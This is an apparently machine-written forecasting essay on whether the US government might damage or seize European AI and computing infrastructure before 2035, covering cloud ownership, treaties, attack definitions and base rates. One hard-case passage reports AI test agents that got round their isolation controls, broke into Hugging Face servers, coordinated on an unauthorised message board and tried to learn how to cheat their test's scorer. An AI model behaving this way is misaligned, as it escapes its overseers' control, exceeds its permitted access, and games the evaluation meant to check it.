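# How likely is a US attack on European AI and computing infrastructure before 2035?

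## Europe's AI and computing infrastructure and who controls it

European AI and computing infrastructure consists of the data centres, cloud companies, AI laboratories, chip industry and public supercomputers that governments, firms and researchers in Europe depend on. Most of it has some tie to the United States, because an American company owns the building, runs the service or designed the chips. The United States is also Europe's chief military ally, so for decades few people had reason to ask whether it might attack such sites. Two recent episodes made the question less far-fetched. CNBC reported in February 2026 that President Trump had at first refused to rule out military action to acquire Greenland, a semi-autonomous Danish territory, before he backtracked. Then in June his government barred the American AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its most advanced models.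 *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (Meyers, 2026) called the ban only the latest reminder of how heavily Europe depends on foreign technology.

Neither episode was an attack. The question is whether the US government will damage, disable or seize computing infrastructure in Europe between December 2026 and the end of 2034. The likelihood depends partly on what infrastructure is in Europe and who would lose if it were destroyed.

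### Five kinds of target

Data centres, which are warehouses of servers with their own power supply and cooling, are the most visible part of this infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together run more than 140 of the largest class in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*. France has announced an AI campus in Paris that would be Europe's largest. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, describes the EU's computing capacity as limited and geographically concentrated. The Commission wants to triple the stock of data centres within five to seven years, but approval for a new one takes about 48 months on average, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report by RAND Europe and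 the Centre for Future Generations. At that rate, an owner who applies in December 2026 would get permission around the end of 2030, halfway through the forecast period.

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The very large ones, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Their European competitors are far smaller. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each hold 2 per cent of the European market, ahead of the French company OVHcloud. A cyber operation could in principle stop a provider's service without damaging its buildings, so the provider and its buildings are separate targets.

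The main European AI laboratory is Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own large language models. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London but has an American parent company. The main things a laboratory could lose are its staff, its access to computers and its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Mistral has released many of its weights openly, so a strike on Paris would not destroy the copies held around the world.

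In chip making, Europe's one company of world importance is ASML, which has its headquarters and main factory at Veldhoven in the Netherlands. It is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The German firm Zeiss supplies the optics. The machines are hard to copy because they are so complex; the laser alone has 457,329 parts, according to Negele and colleagues. Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars on their own EUV tools and failed. Europe's fabrication plants, or fabs, matter less to AI. The main ones include Intel's at Leixlip in Ireland and those of Infineon, Bosch and the American company GlobalFoundries around Dresden in eastern Germany. They make processors for computers and chips for cars and industry, while the specialised chips that train AI models come mainly from Taiwan.

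Public supercomputers are the part of Europe's computing infrastructure that European states own outright. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, runs on roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, and LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, uses AMD chips. The EU is setting up "AI factories" around such machines to give companies and researchers computing power and technical help. The Commission plans to follow these with three to five "gigafactories" by 2027–8, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Five would hold about 500,000 chips, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025.

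### Who owns what stands on European soil

The location of a data centre is a poor guide to who controls it. The best primary figures on control come from the market analyst Synergy Research Group, in *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Europeans spent €61 billion on cloud infrastructure services in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 70 per cent of the market, and all European providers together took 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017. The European providers more than tripled their revenue in those years, but the market grew sixfold.

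Press accounts often give a different share, 83 per cent, which comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of January 2026. According to the Slovenian article *Evropa se pripravlja na scenarij iz nočne more* (2026), the *Journal* reported that five American companies held 83 per cent of the European cloud infrastructure market in 2024, and that European customers paid them more than €20 billion. Those figures imply a total market of about €25 billion, less than half of Synergy's figure, probably because the *Journal* defined the market more narrowly. The two shares are still compatible, because the *Journal*'s covers five companies and Synergy's covers three.

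Torre News' *These four charts show how reliant Europe is on U.S. digital infrastructure* (2026), a repost of a February 2026 CNBC article with updated Synergy data, gives US companies 85 per cent of the European cloud market. Patria.cz's *Americký cloud vládne Evropě. Tržní podíl domácích hráčů je pod 15 procenty* draws on the same data and puts the European share for 2025 just below 15 per cent. Together, these figures leave almost no room for the Asian providers that Synergy counted in summer 2025, so 85 per cent looks like a rounded upper estimate. It is safe to say that US companies hold more than four-fifths of the market by revenue. Revenue is an imperfect guide to who owns the buildings, because cloud companies also rent space in other companies' data centres.

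The Commission hopes to double European providers' share of the European cloud market to 30 per cent by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Even if it succeeds, non-European companies will still hold about 70 per cent of the market at the end of the forecast period. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, doubts that the shares will change much. American providers invest some €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which he calls "an impossible hill to climb" for any challenger. In November 2026 members of the European Parliament were pressing public bodies to buy more European cloud services, and Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) still described the European alternatives as a fraction of the size of those three companies.

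### Europe's share of AI compute and its distance from the frontier

Compute means the chips that train and run AI systems and the data centres that house and power them. Negele and colleagues estimate that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 14 per cent and the EU nearly 5 per cent. They advise caution, as the underlying dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government-owned ones. Europe relies heavily on public machines, so the dataset may well overstate its share. The estimate counts machines by location, so the EU's share includes some that belong to American companies. It excludes the United Kingdom.

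Europe's share of compute may not rise even if its own capacity grows. The same paper projected that the gap with the United States would stay constant or widen, because the United States might itself triple its data-centre capacity between 2023 and 2027. Electricity also cost European industry 158 per cent more than US industry in 2023.

The report put Europe's models 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones, based on test scores from 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral's Magistral Medium scored 75.3 per cent, China's DeepSeek V3.1 85.1 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 88 per cent. Europe produced three notable models in 2024, excluding Google DeepMind's, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China. The gap in revenue was wider still, with Mistral's at $30 million in 2024 and OpenAI's running at $10 billion a year by June 2025.

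These numbers are old for this field, since the authors stopped collecting material in November 2025. They thought the gap was more likely to widen than to close, because the leading companies were beginning to use AI to automate their own research. The lag in months shows how long ago the leaders were where Mistral is now, but a laboratory with much less compute may need far longer than that to reach the leaders' current level. On the 2025 evidence, no European-owned laboratory was competing for first place.

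### Dependence in both directions

Europe depends on foreign companies for AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate their design, and Asian manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make them. The Next Web's *Europe’s cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one* puts Europe's share of world semiconductor output at less than 10 per cent. The EU's target is 20 per cent by 2030. American firms also hold 59 per cent of the European market for business software, according to Patria.cz, even though this is the one field where a European company, SAP, is a leader. When two European businesses deal with each other, at least one of them is highly likely to run on an American company's infrastructure, according to CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*.

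The Commission met the same problem when it recently sought bids for "sovereign" cloud services. Meyers reports that it found no European firm that could meet the strictest requirement, which was to use no hardware under non-European control. The US can also restrict supply through export controls, which are rules that require government permission before certain goods, software or access can go to foreigners. These controls apply to advanced chips. The Biden administration wrote a rule, since revoked, that limited the number of such chips 18 EU member states could buy. A loss of service caused by this kind of law is a legal shut-off, which can happen without an attack.

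The United States depends on Europe most for ASML's EUV machines, which are used to make almost every advanced AI chip. Negele and colleagues identify only a partial exception, a recent Huawei chip. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, including Nvidia's, and cannot expand its production lines or maintain them for long without ASML. Destroying ASML's factory would therefore damage the AI industry in the United States as well as everywhere else.

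ASML gives Europe less leverage over the United States than its monopoly suggests. Its laser division, Cymer, is American, and so is a substantial part of its workforce. The US Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to foreign-made goods that derive from American technology. Under US pressure, the Dutch government blocked exports of EUV machines to China and later tightened controls on some older types. Negele and colleagues add that if Europe withheld equipment in a dispute with the United States, it would risk its own supply of American security, cloud services and energy, which makes for "a kind of mutual deterrence".

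American companies also stand to lose the European market. With 70 per cent of a €61 billion market, the three hyperscalers took in roughly €43 billion from European cloud customers in 2024. Beyond technology, trade and investment between the United States and the EU came to €1.6 trillion in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Washington could activate a kill switch to terminate European access*.

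How much this restrains the United States is disputed. Meyers considers Europe's technological dependence one-sided and concludes that a hostile administration in Washington has little need to take European responses into account. The argument is strong for economic pressure, where the harm to the United States comes from Europe's response. It applies poorly to bombing or sabotage, because a hyperscale data centre in Ireland or Germany usually belongs to an American company, which would suffer the loss before any European government responded.

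Mistral, OVHcloud and other European cloud providers, the public supercomputers and the future AI gigafactories are European-owned, and American industry could carry on without them. Nvidia and AMD have already been paid for the chips in the JUPITER and LUMI supercomputers. If the United States ever attacked computing infrastructure in Europe as an end in itself, these are the sites it could hit with the least harm to its own companies. For now, they are a small part of the computing infrastructure in Europe.

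### The two defence clauses

Two treaty clauses commit European states to defend one another against armed attack, but neither covers the loss of a service. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, NATO members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and each must help the victim with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The United States is the treaty's strongest member, and the article has no separate rule for an attack by one member on another.

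The EU's mutual assistance clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, requires member states to give "aid and assistance by all the means in their power" to a member that suffers armed aggression on its territory. The United States is not part of this arrangement, but neither is the United Kingdom, which has one of Europe's two largest cloud markets and is home to Google DeepMind.

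## Deciding what counts as an attack

Neither treaty defines an armed attack, so governments would have to decide what counts as one during a crisis, while a forecaster has to decide beforehand. In January 2026, US special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro from his compound in Caracas in a raid that killed 75 people. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. Quartz reported that the betting site Polymarket ruled the raid was not an invasion, because its contract required an offensive intended to establish control over part of the country. Everyday words cause the same problem. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on lab-grown meat that needed an arbiter because nobody had defined what it means to "regularly sell" something in a "restaurant".

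*‘Operationalizable’ questions* offers people who write forecasting questions a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant look into the future and give a definite answer? "Will the United States attack Europe's AI?" fails because it doesn't specify who must do what, to which sites, and how much damage must result.

### Who has to act

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted rules for deciding when an act belongs to a state (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). Anything that soldiers, spies or officials do in that capacity is the state's act, even if they exceed their orders. A contractor's act belongs to the state if the law gives the contractor governmental powers, or if the contractor follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control. A private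 company's independent acts don't belong to the state unless the government later adopts them as its own.

These rules suit the forecast because American law allows for the government's use of outsiders in covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to approve each covert action in a written "finding" that states whether any third party will help carry it out. A definition limited to people on the federal payroll would miss operations that rely on third parties.

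Attacks involving allies are harder to classify. According to the United Nations commentary on the 2001 rules, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible only for its help, while a state that directs and controls the other is responsible for the act itself. If British agents sabotaged a laboratory in France with help from American intelligence, it would be a British attack. It would count as American if Washington had chosen the laboratory and run the operation through the British.

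### Which sites count

One could define the target by its location or its owner. Ownership has some appeal because losing Mistral's computers would hurt Europe wherever they were. But an ownership test would leave out most of the infrastructure Europeans use, because American companies hold so much of the cloud market. It would also bring in disputes over European property in Virginia or Texas, where American courts have ordinary jurisdiction.

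Location is a better test than ownership. A Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt counts because it stands on German soil, German customers depend on it, and bombing it would be a use of force against Germany whoever owned it. "Europe" here means the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, excluding Greenland and overseas territories. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine are also excluded because an American strike there would be part of a different kind of war.

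### Damage, disabling and seizure, but not spying

Spying among allies is common, so a forecast that counted it as an attack would mostly measure espionage. But an intruder can use the same access to copy a file or to delete it. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) argues that modern cyber operations blend attack, information operations and intelligence collection, so the purpose of an intrusion is often a poor guide to whether it counts as an attack.

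The effect is easier to judge. An old Pentagon definition of computer network attack, in a document held by the National Security Archive, covers operations that disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information or the systems that hold it, but does not list copying. If an American agency stole the weights of an unreleased European model, the theft would not count as an attack, because the laboratory would lose its secret but still have its model. Deleting or secretly altering the weights would count. Hidden access that nobody has yet used to cause harm does not count either, although the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* lists "preparation of the environment" among the purposes for which the military may operate in foreign networks.

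### How much harm

American doctrine describes attacks by their level and duration but doesn't set a threshold for either. A 2013 manual, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine*, referred to degrading, disrupting or destroying a target "by a specified level for a specified time". Commanders set the level and time for each operation, whereas a forecaster has to use judgement to choose one threshold for all cases.

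A reasonable minimum for an attack is a 24-hour outage that stops most of the work at a site or service drawing at least one megawatt of power. This excludes brief interruptions and the loss of a few servers at a small hosting firm. An incident should also count if it causes at least €10 million in losses of equipment, data or work, because someone who corrupted a laboratory's training data could waste months of work without stopping any machines. Armed seizure needs no minimum, because most people would call it an attack if US troops occupied ASML's factory even for an afternoon, whatever the financial loss.

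### Whose word settles it

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, one of the main forecasting platforms, call resolution criteria (the rules for settling a question) the backbone of a question. For covert operations, the standard of proof is the hard part to set. An American admission would be the best evidence, but requiring one would let the US government decide the result by staying silent. Newspaper quotes from anonymous officials are too weak. A formal finding by the host government is stronger, but a government that relies on American protection may prefer not to publish one.

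Any of three kinds of evidence should be enough to attribute an attack to the US: an acknowledgement by the US government; a formal attribution by the host state, the EU, a court or a parliamentary inquiry after an investigation; or internal documents that at least two news organisations have independently authenticated. A politician's accusation is not enough, nor is a security company's remark that the methods look American.

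An attack counts only if its harm begins by 31 December 2034. If American operatives hid malicious code in a supercomputer in 2033 and triggered it in 2035, the attack would not count, even though the decision to attack came before the deadline.

### The four categories

These choices produce four categories. In an open attack, US forces physically destroy infrastructure or seize it by armed force, and Washington does not hide the attack. In a covert attack, the US government carries out physical sabotage or a damaging cyber operation that it does not intend to acknowledge. In a third-party operation, the United States changes or deletes data on a server in Europe to hit someone else, such as a terrorist group. In a legal shut-off, a company withdraws a service or product because US law, sanctions or export controls require it to.

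"Covert attack" is broader here than the American legal term "covert action", which excludes secret military cyber operations because the U.S. Code classes them as "traditional military activity". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that Congress wrote these definitions partly to settle which of its committees should oversee what. The category includes attacks by both the CIA and the military's Cyber Command, because the difference would not matter to the owner of a wrecked data centre. A cyber attack that Washington announced at once would fit neither the open nor the covert definition as worded, but it is grouped with the covert attacks because it uses the same methods.

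The headline figure covers open and covert attacks. In both, the US government decides to harm infrastructure in an allied or friendly country, but it admits only to the open ones. The other two categories, third-party operations and legal shut-offs, have separate figures because they are far more common. The United States carried out a third-party operation in 2016 against Islamic State material on foreign servers, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was a legal shut-off. A combined probability for all four categories would be close to 100% and almost useless for judging the risk of bombing or sabotage.

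Third-party operations also fit standing American policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes a strategy of "defending forward", in which the military disrupts malicious activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. That source may be in Europe, since hackers and terrorists can rent servers in Amsterdam. But the exception covers only the third party's own data. If the United States disabled a whole Dutch data centre to stop one foreign tenant, that would count as a covert attack, because the Dutch owner and the other customers would lose their service too.

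Police seizures made with the host state's consent fall into none of the four categories. When German police remove servers from a German data centre at the FBI's request, Germany is enforcing its own law on its own territory. Under the 2001 rules, an act does not wrong a state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. If American agents had permission to copy a criminal group's server but also wiped the other machines in the building, the consent would not cover the wiping. An American warrant does not replace the host state's consent, because an act can be lawful under American law and still breach international law.

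### Hard cases

In the most instructive recent case, which involved no government, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, reported that an autonomous system had carried out tens of thousands of actions but could not identify whose system it was. OpenAI made the connection the same day and announced it on 21 July.

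The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got round the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and some private data. METR, a safety research organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. METR did not investigate the extent of the security compromise, so the account of what the agents reached comes from OpenAI.

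An American company's software attacked another company's computers, but that did not make the attack an act of the United States. OpenAI was running an internal test, not exercising governmental powers or following government instructions, and it described the agents' behaviour as actions "that no human directed". Nothing in either account suggests that the US government later adopted the intrusion as its own. The case would therefore fail the actor test even if every server had been in Europe. It would probably also fail the harm test, because OpenAI describes mainly unauthorised access and copying.

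The answer could change if a government agency had been running the agents. Under the 2001 rules, a state is responsible for what its agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions, so the intrusion would probably count as an act of the United States. It would be a deliberate attack on Europe only if officials had chosen the target or knowingly let the intrusion continue.

Other borderline cases come out as follows.

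| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A US order forces Microsoft to suspend a European customer's account | Legal shut-off | The company withdraws its own service |
| A secret US order makes a supplier wipe machines that a European customer owns | Covert attack | The supplier damages someone else's property on government instructions |
| American malware aimed at Russia spreads to a Finnish data centre | Not in the headline figure | Nobody in Washington chose the Finnish site |
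| Estonia, under invasion, asks US forces to destroy a data centre before it falls | Not an attack | The host state consents |
| US forces occupy Greenland | Not in the headline figure | The target is territory outside Europe as defined here |

### An attack can stay secret past the deadline

Whether a covert attack occurs before 2035 and whether it is publicly established by a certain date are separate questions with separate probabilities. Covert operations leave records, since the president signs a finding or the Pentagon briefs the defence committees of Congress, but the public may see nothing for decades. Tetlock's clairvoyant could tell whether an attack took place, but a forecasting platform can resolve the question only on what has been established by its deadline.

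Whether an attack happened and whether it is publicly proven by the deadline would almost always have the same answer if the attack were open. For covert attacks, the chance of public proof by a given date is the chance of an attack in each year multiplied by the chance that it comes to light by that date, added up over the period. Attacks late in the period have the least time to surface. Suppose, for illustration, that a covert attack was equally likely in each year from 2027 to 2034, and that each one still hidden had a 10 per cent chance of coming to light every year. About a third would be public by the end of 2034, and about three-quarters by the end of 2044. On those assumptions, a 3 per cent chance that a covert attack occurs would mean only a 1 per cent chance that the public knows of it by the end of 2034. An official inquiry might also blame the United States for something it did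 not do.

The headline figure is the probability that an attack occurs, whether or not it becomes public, since a secret attack does as much damage as a known one. A forecasting platform needs a question it can resolve, so the text below has two parts. Part B allows ten more years for evidence to emerge, though it will still miss any attack that stays hidden beyond 2044. The wording follows Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* in using absolute dates and leaving the decision to the platform or an outside party.

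**Will the US government attack AI or computing infrastructure in Europe between December 1, 2026 and December 31, 2034?** An attack takes place if the US government deliberately damages, disables or seizes a data centre, cloud provider, AI laboratory, chip plant or supercomputer in Europe without the host state's valid consent, and the harm begins between these dates. The US government includes its armed forces, its agencies and anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, but it includes another state only if the United States directs and controls the operation. Europe means the EU's member states as of December 1, 2026, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, excluding Greenland and overseas territories. The owner's nationality is irrelevant. The harm must either stop most of the work for 24 hours at a site or service drawing at least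 one megawatt, or cause a loss of at least €10 million in equipment, data or spoiled work. Armed seizure counts whatever its length or cost. Spying, accidental spillover, and the withdrawal of a service or product under US law do not count, nor does a cyber operation that alters or deletes only the data of a third party, such as a terrorist group, using a server in Europe. Sufficient evidence is an acknowledgement by the US government; a formal attribution, after investigation, by the host state, the EU, a court or a parliamentary inquiry; or internal documents that at least two news organisations have independently authenticated. Part A resolves Yes if such evidence is public by December 31, 2034, and Part B if it is public by December 31, 2044. Otherwise each part resolves No. The platform's administrators decide any dispute.

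## Counting open military force between the United States and its European allies

The United States has not openly attacked a European ally in the 77 years since NATO was founded in 1949. That record is the natural starting point for estimating the chance of an open attack, but it doesn't make the chance zero. The estimate depends on how one counts and on whether the conditions that have prevented an attack still hold.

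### Force inside the alliance

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a widely used data set, covers cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The project publishes files on individual disputes but no total for disputes between the United States and its European allies.

Such a total would mean little without a close look at each case. Some disputes qualify only because a government protested at the treatment of private citizens, such as a fishing crew. *Summary Statistics of the Protest-Dependent (P-D) Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Data Set* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) treats these separately. The *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, a corrected version of an earlier release, recommends dropping 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent of the total, because they don't meet the project's criteria.

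*Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, a university course page, has a table of interstate wars that omits the two world wars. The last war it lists between the United States and a west European country is the 1898 war with Spain. Since 1949, NATO members have fought each other in only one war. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 and fought both Greek and Cypriot forces, and 720 to 1,560 people died in battle.

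Allies have used lesser force more often, mostly at sea. The political scientist Sara Mitchell writes in Good Authority that 43 per cent of militarised disputes between democracies from 1946 to 1992 concerned offshore fishing, oil or minerals. In the Cod Wars, three disputes between the 1950s and 1970s, Iceland extended its fishing limits and Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers. Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets and fired on some of the trawlers. In 1995, during a dispute over turbot fishing, a Canadian patrol fired across the bow of a Spanish trawler and seized it.

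American and Italian troops came close to shooting at each other in October 1985. US fighters had forced an Egyptian airliner carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* to land at Sigonella, a base in Sicily. American special forces surrounded the plane, and Italian troops surrounded the Americans. The United States wanted custody of the hijackers, but Italy insisted on its jurisdiction, and the Americans gave way. This was a display of force on an ally's soil but not an attack.

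During a NATO exercise in the Aegean in October 1992, the aircraft carrier USS *Saratoga* fired two Sea Sparrow missiles into the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet*, killing five of its crew and injuring 22. The launch was an accident, so it does not belong in a count of attacks.

The United States used financial pressure to stop two allies during the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France had joined Israel in invading Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal, and President Eisenhower wanted them out. The crisis had set off a run on the pound, and his government blocked Britain's access to loans from the International Monetary Fund until London agreed to withdraw. The course page's table puts the United States on the same side as Britain and France, because all three were in dispute with Egypt and the Soviet Union, so a count of armed force misses this coercion. The episode also helps explain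 why the count is zero, since Washington could get its way without using force.

### From zero attacks to a probability

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of an attack, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After *n* years without an attack, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). After 77 such years, it is 1/79, or 1.3 per cent. If the next year also passes without an attack, the chance falls to 1/80, and so on.

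The chance of eight peaceful years in a row is 78/79 × 79/80 × … × 85/86. Most of the terms cancel, leaving 78/86. The chance of at least one attack is therefore 1 − 78/86, or about 9 per cent.

The starting assumption is hard to defend, because it treats a rate of attacks in nine years out of ten as just as likely as a rate of one year in ten, and nobody in 1949 believed that. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to very low rates. With this prior and a constant average rate of attacks, the chance of an attack in the next eight years, after 77 years without one, is 1 − √(77/85), or about 5 per cent.

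Both figures use the year as the unit, but there are other reasonable choices.

| What is counted | Past, with no attack | Ahead | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1949 | 77 | 8 | 9% | 5% |
| Four-year presidential terms since 1949 | 19 | 2 | 9% | 5% |
| Years since the Soviet Union dissolved | 35 | 8 | 18% | 10% |
| US–ally pairs, one for each ally in each year | about 1,320 | 240 | 15% | 8% |

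Counting in longer or shorter periods changes the estimate almost not at all, as the row for presidential terms shows. The starting date matters much more. Someone who thinks the Soviet threat held the alliance together can count only the years since 1991, which doubles the estimate.

Counting pairs, each made up of the United States and one European ally, also raises the estimate, because the alliance has grown. NATO had ten European members in 1949 and has 30 today, including Turkey. Adding up the years since each one joined gives about 1,320 pair-years without an attack, and the next eight years would add 240 more. If membership had stayed constant, counting pairs or years would give nearly the same answer. The higher figure is right only if each new ally brings a separate risk. An attack would more probably follow from a change in Washington that affected relations with all the allies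 at once, and in that case years are the better unit.

Counting each pair of countries separately can also give absurd results. Applying Laplace's rule to each ally on its own, as though 77 years of peace with Norway were no guide to relations with Sweden, gives a more than 99.9 per cent chance of a US attack on at least one ally by the end of 2034. Sweden joined NATO only in 2024, so its own record is too short to outweigh the rule's starting assumption.

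A single past attack in 77 years would also raise Laplace's figure from 9 to 18 per cent. The *Muavenet* doesn't qualify, but Panama might if the class included allies outside Europe. The United States invaded Panama in 1989 even though both countries belonged to the Rio Treaty of 1947, under which an armed attack on one American state counts as an attack on all. Panama is a poor guide to Germany or France, however, because it was a small country in a region where the United States had often intervened.

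All these figures are calculated from a record of no attacks, without any other knowledge of the countries involved. They also cover any deliberate armed attack on a European ally, including one on a port, an airbase or an island. NATO membership doesn't quite match the forecast's definition of Europe, since Turkey is in the alliance and Ireland, which has many data centres, is not.

The chance of an attack on computing infrastructure is the chance of any attack multiplied by the share of attacks that would hit such sites. There are no past cases from which to measure that share, so the figure used here, one in ten, is a judgement. It is probably too high, because armed forces usually aim first at an opponent's weapons, bases and leaders, and because American companies own many of the largest data centres in Europe. With that share, the chance of an attack on computing infrastructure is 0.5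 to 0.9 per cent when the unit is years and 0.8 to 1.5 per cent when the unit is pairs.

### Why the count is zero

Political scientists have long noticed that democracies almost never go to war with one another, a pattern some call "as close as anything we have to an empirical law". One explanation is that elections and legislatures make it hard for leaders to start wars, though these institutions have not stopped democracies from attacking dictatorships. Another is that democracies trust governments they recognise as fellow democracies. That restraint depends on what the people in power believe, so it would weaken under a president who saw European governments as opponents, even if both sides kept holding free elections.

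The democratic peace also offers less protection against limited force than against war. Hellmann and Herborth (2008), in *Fishing in the mild West*, studied the Cod Wars and the turbot dispute and concluded that governments used force because they presumed that worse violence was impossible. An American president could be at least as confident that Denmark or the Netherlands would not go to war over one destroyed building. However, the fishing disputes usually accompanied efforts to get new international rules, and they were about boats in contested waters, whereas a data centre near Amsterdam stands on undisputed land.

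A military conflict would put trade between the two sides at risk. Statistical studies covering 1885 to 1992 found that pairs of states that traded more had fewer militarised disputes, especially deadly ones. The United States and the EU still trade on a very large scale, so this restraint is largely intact. The same research found that formal allies were no less prone to disputes than other states, after accounting for trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the treaty alone.

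NATO restrains the United States mainly because Washington would lose military support in Europe if it broke up the alliance. Article 5 can be triggered only unanimously (Fortune, 2026), so members could not invoke it against an American attack. Gruica compares the Greenland dispute with Cyprus in 1974 and finds that the alliance cannot arbitrate territorial disputes between its members. But American forces in Europe rely on host countries for bases, airspace and supplies. Iceland has no army, yet it got much of what it wanted in the Cod Wars, partly because it could threaten to close the NATO base at Keflavik. A country that hosts American troops today has similar leverage as long as Washington wants to keep troops there.

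Washington may now value the alliance less, and this restraint on an attack has probably weakened more than any other. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, President Trump asked the allies for support. According to Martinez Machain (2026), Britain and some others offered limited help, Spain refused any, and the opposition then hardened. She considers these divisions a major challenge to NATO's long-term viability. A president who already thinks the alliance is a bad deal would have less to lose by attacking one of its members.

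### What Congress can stop

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Congress has not done so since the Second World War. Congress tried to regain control with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to end a military deployment within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. Telegraph India's *War Powers Resolution on Iran* lists the ways presidents have avoided this limit. President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 even though the House rejected a resolution approving the campaign. In 2011 President Obama argued that the American role in Libya was too small for the 60-day limit to apply.

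The time limit hardly matters for an attack on computing infrastructure, because bombing a data centre might take one night. Congress could punish the president afterwards. To prevent the attack, it would have to know of the plan and pass a binding law in time, which would require a two-thirds majority in both chambers if the president vetoed it.

The votes of 2026 show that Congress is far from that. In January the Senate voted 51 to 50 to shelve a resolution limiting further military action in Venezuela, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Mint's *Why Congress can’t claw back war powers from Trump* reported that a House resolution then failed in a 215 to 215 tie, 19 days after the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. In March the Senate voted 53 to 47 to reject limits on the Iran war.

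Congress finally passed a war powers resolution on Iran in June, with a Senate vote of 50 to 48. The measure was symbolic, and the White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). A month later, the House voted again to direct the president to end the war, CBS News reported in *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers* (2026).

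Even failed resolutions can have some effect, especially when Congress can anticipate the operation. Two Republican senators, Josh Hawley and Todd Young, changed sides on Venezuela only after officials assured them that the administration had no plans to send ground troops and would ask Congress first if that changed. Senator Tim Kaine, who sponsored the measure, said in Roll Call's *Senators plot more war powers efforts despite Venezuela setback* (2026) that such votes "actually have an effect on White House behavior".

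Congress would probably resist an attack on a European ally more strongly than one on Venezuela. When Senator Ruben Gallego proposed in January to require congressional approval for any action involving Greenland, the Republican majority leader, John Thune, did not defend an invasion but said nobody was "contemplating seriously" such a move, according to Newsmax's *Senate Democrats Move to Curb Trump's Greenland Talk* (2026). Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, which will let them run committees, hold hearings and have more say over the military budget. They will still need many Republican votes to override a veto. In November Senate Republicans defeated yet another Iran resolution, according to Newsroom America's summary of *USA Today*'s reporting.

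### Iran, Venezuela and the case for a higher rate

The United States has used force unusually freely since mid-2025. It bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June of that year and later began striking boats near Venezuela. It then imposed a naval blockade on Venezuela, launched an operation to capture Maduro, and went on to conduct a sweeping bombing campaign in Iran, according to WTOP News' *Fight over Trump’s Iran war powers comes after a long stretch* (2026). If Washington has become more willing to use force, the average over the past 77 years underestimates the risk over the next eight.

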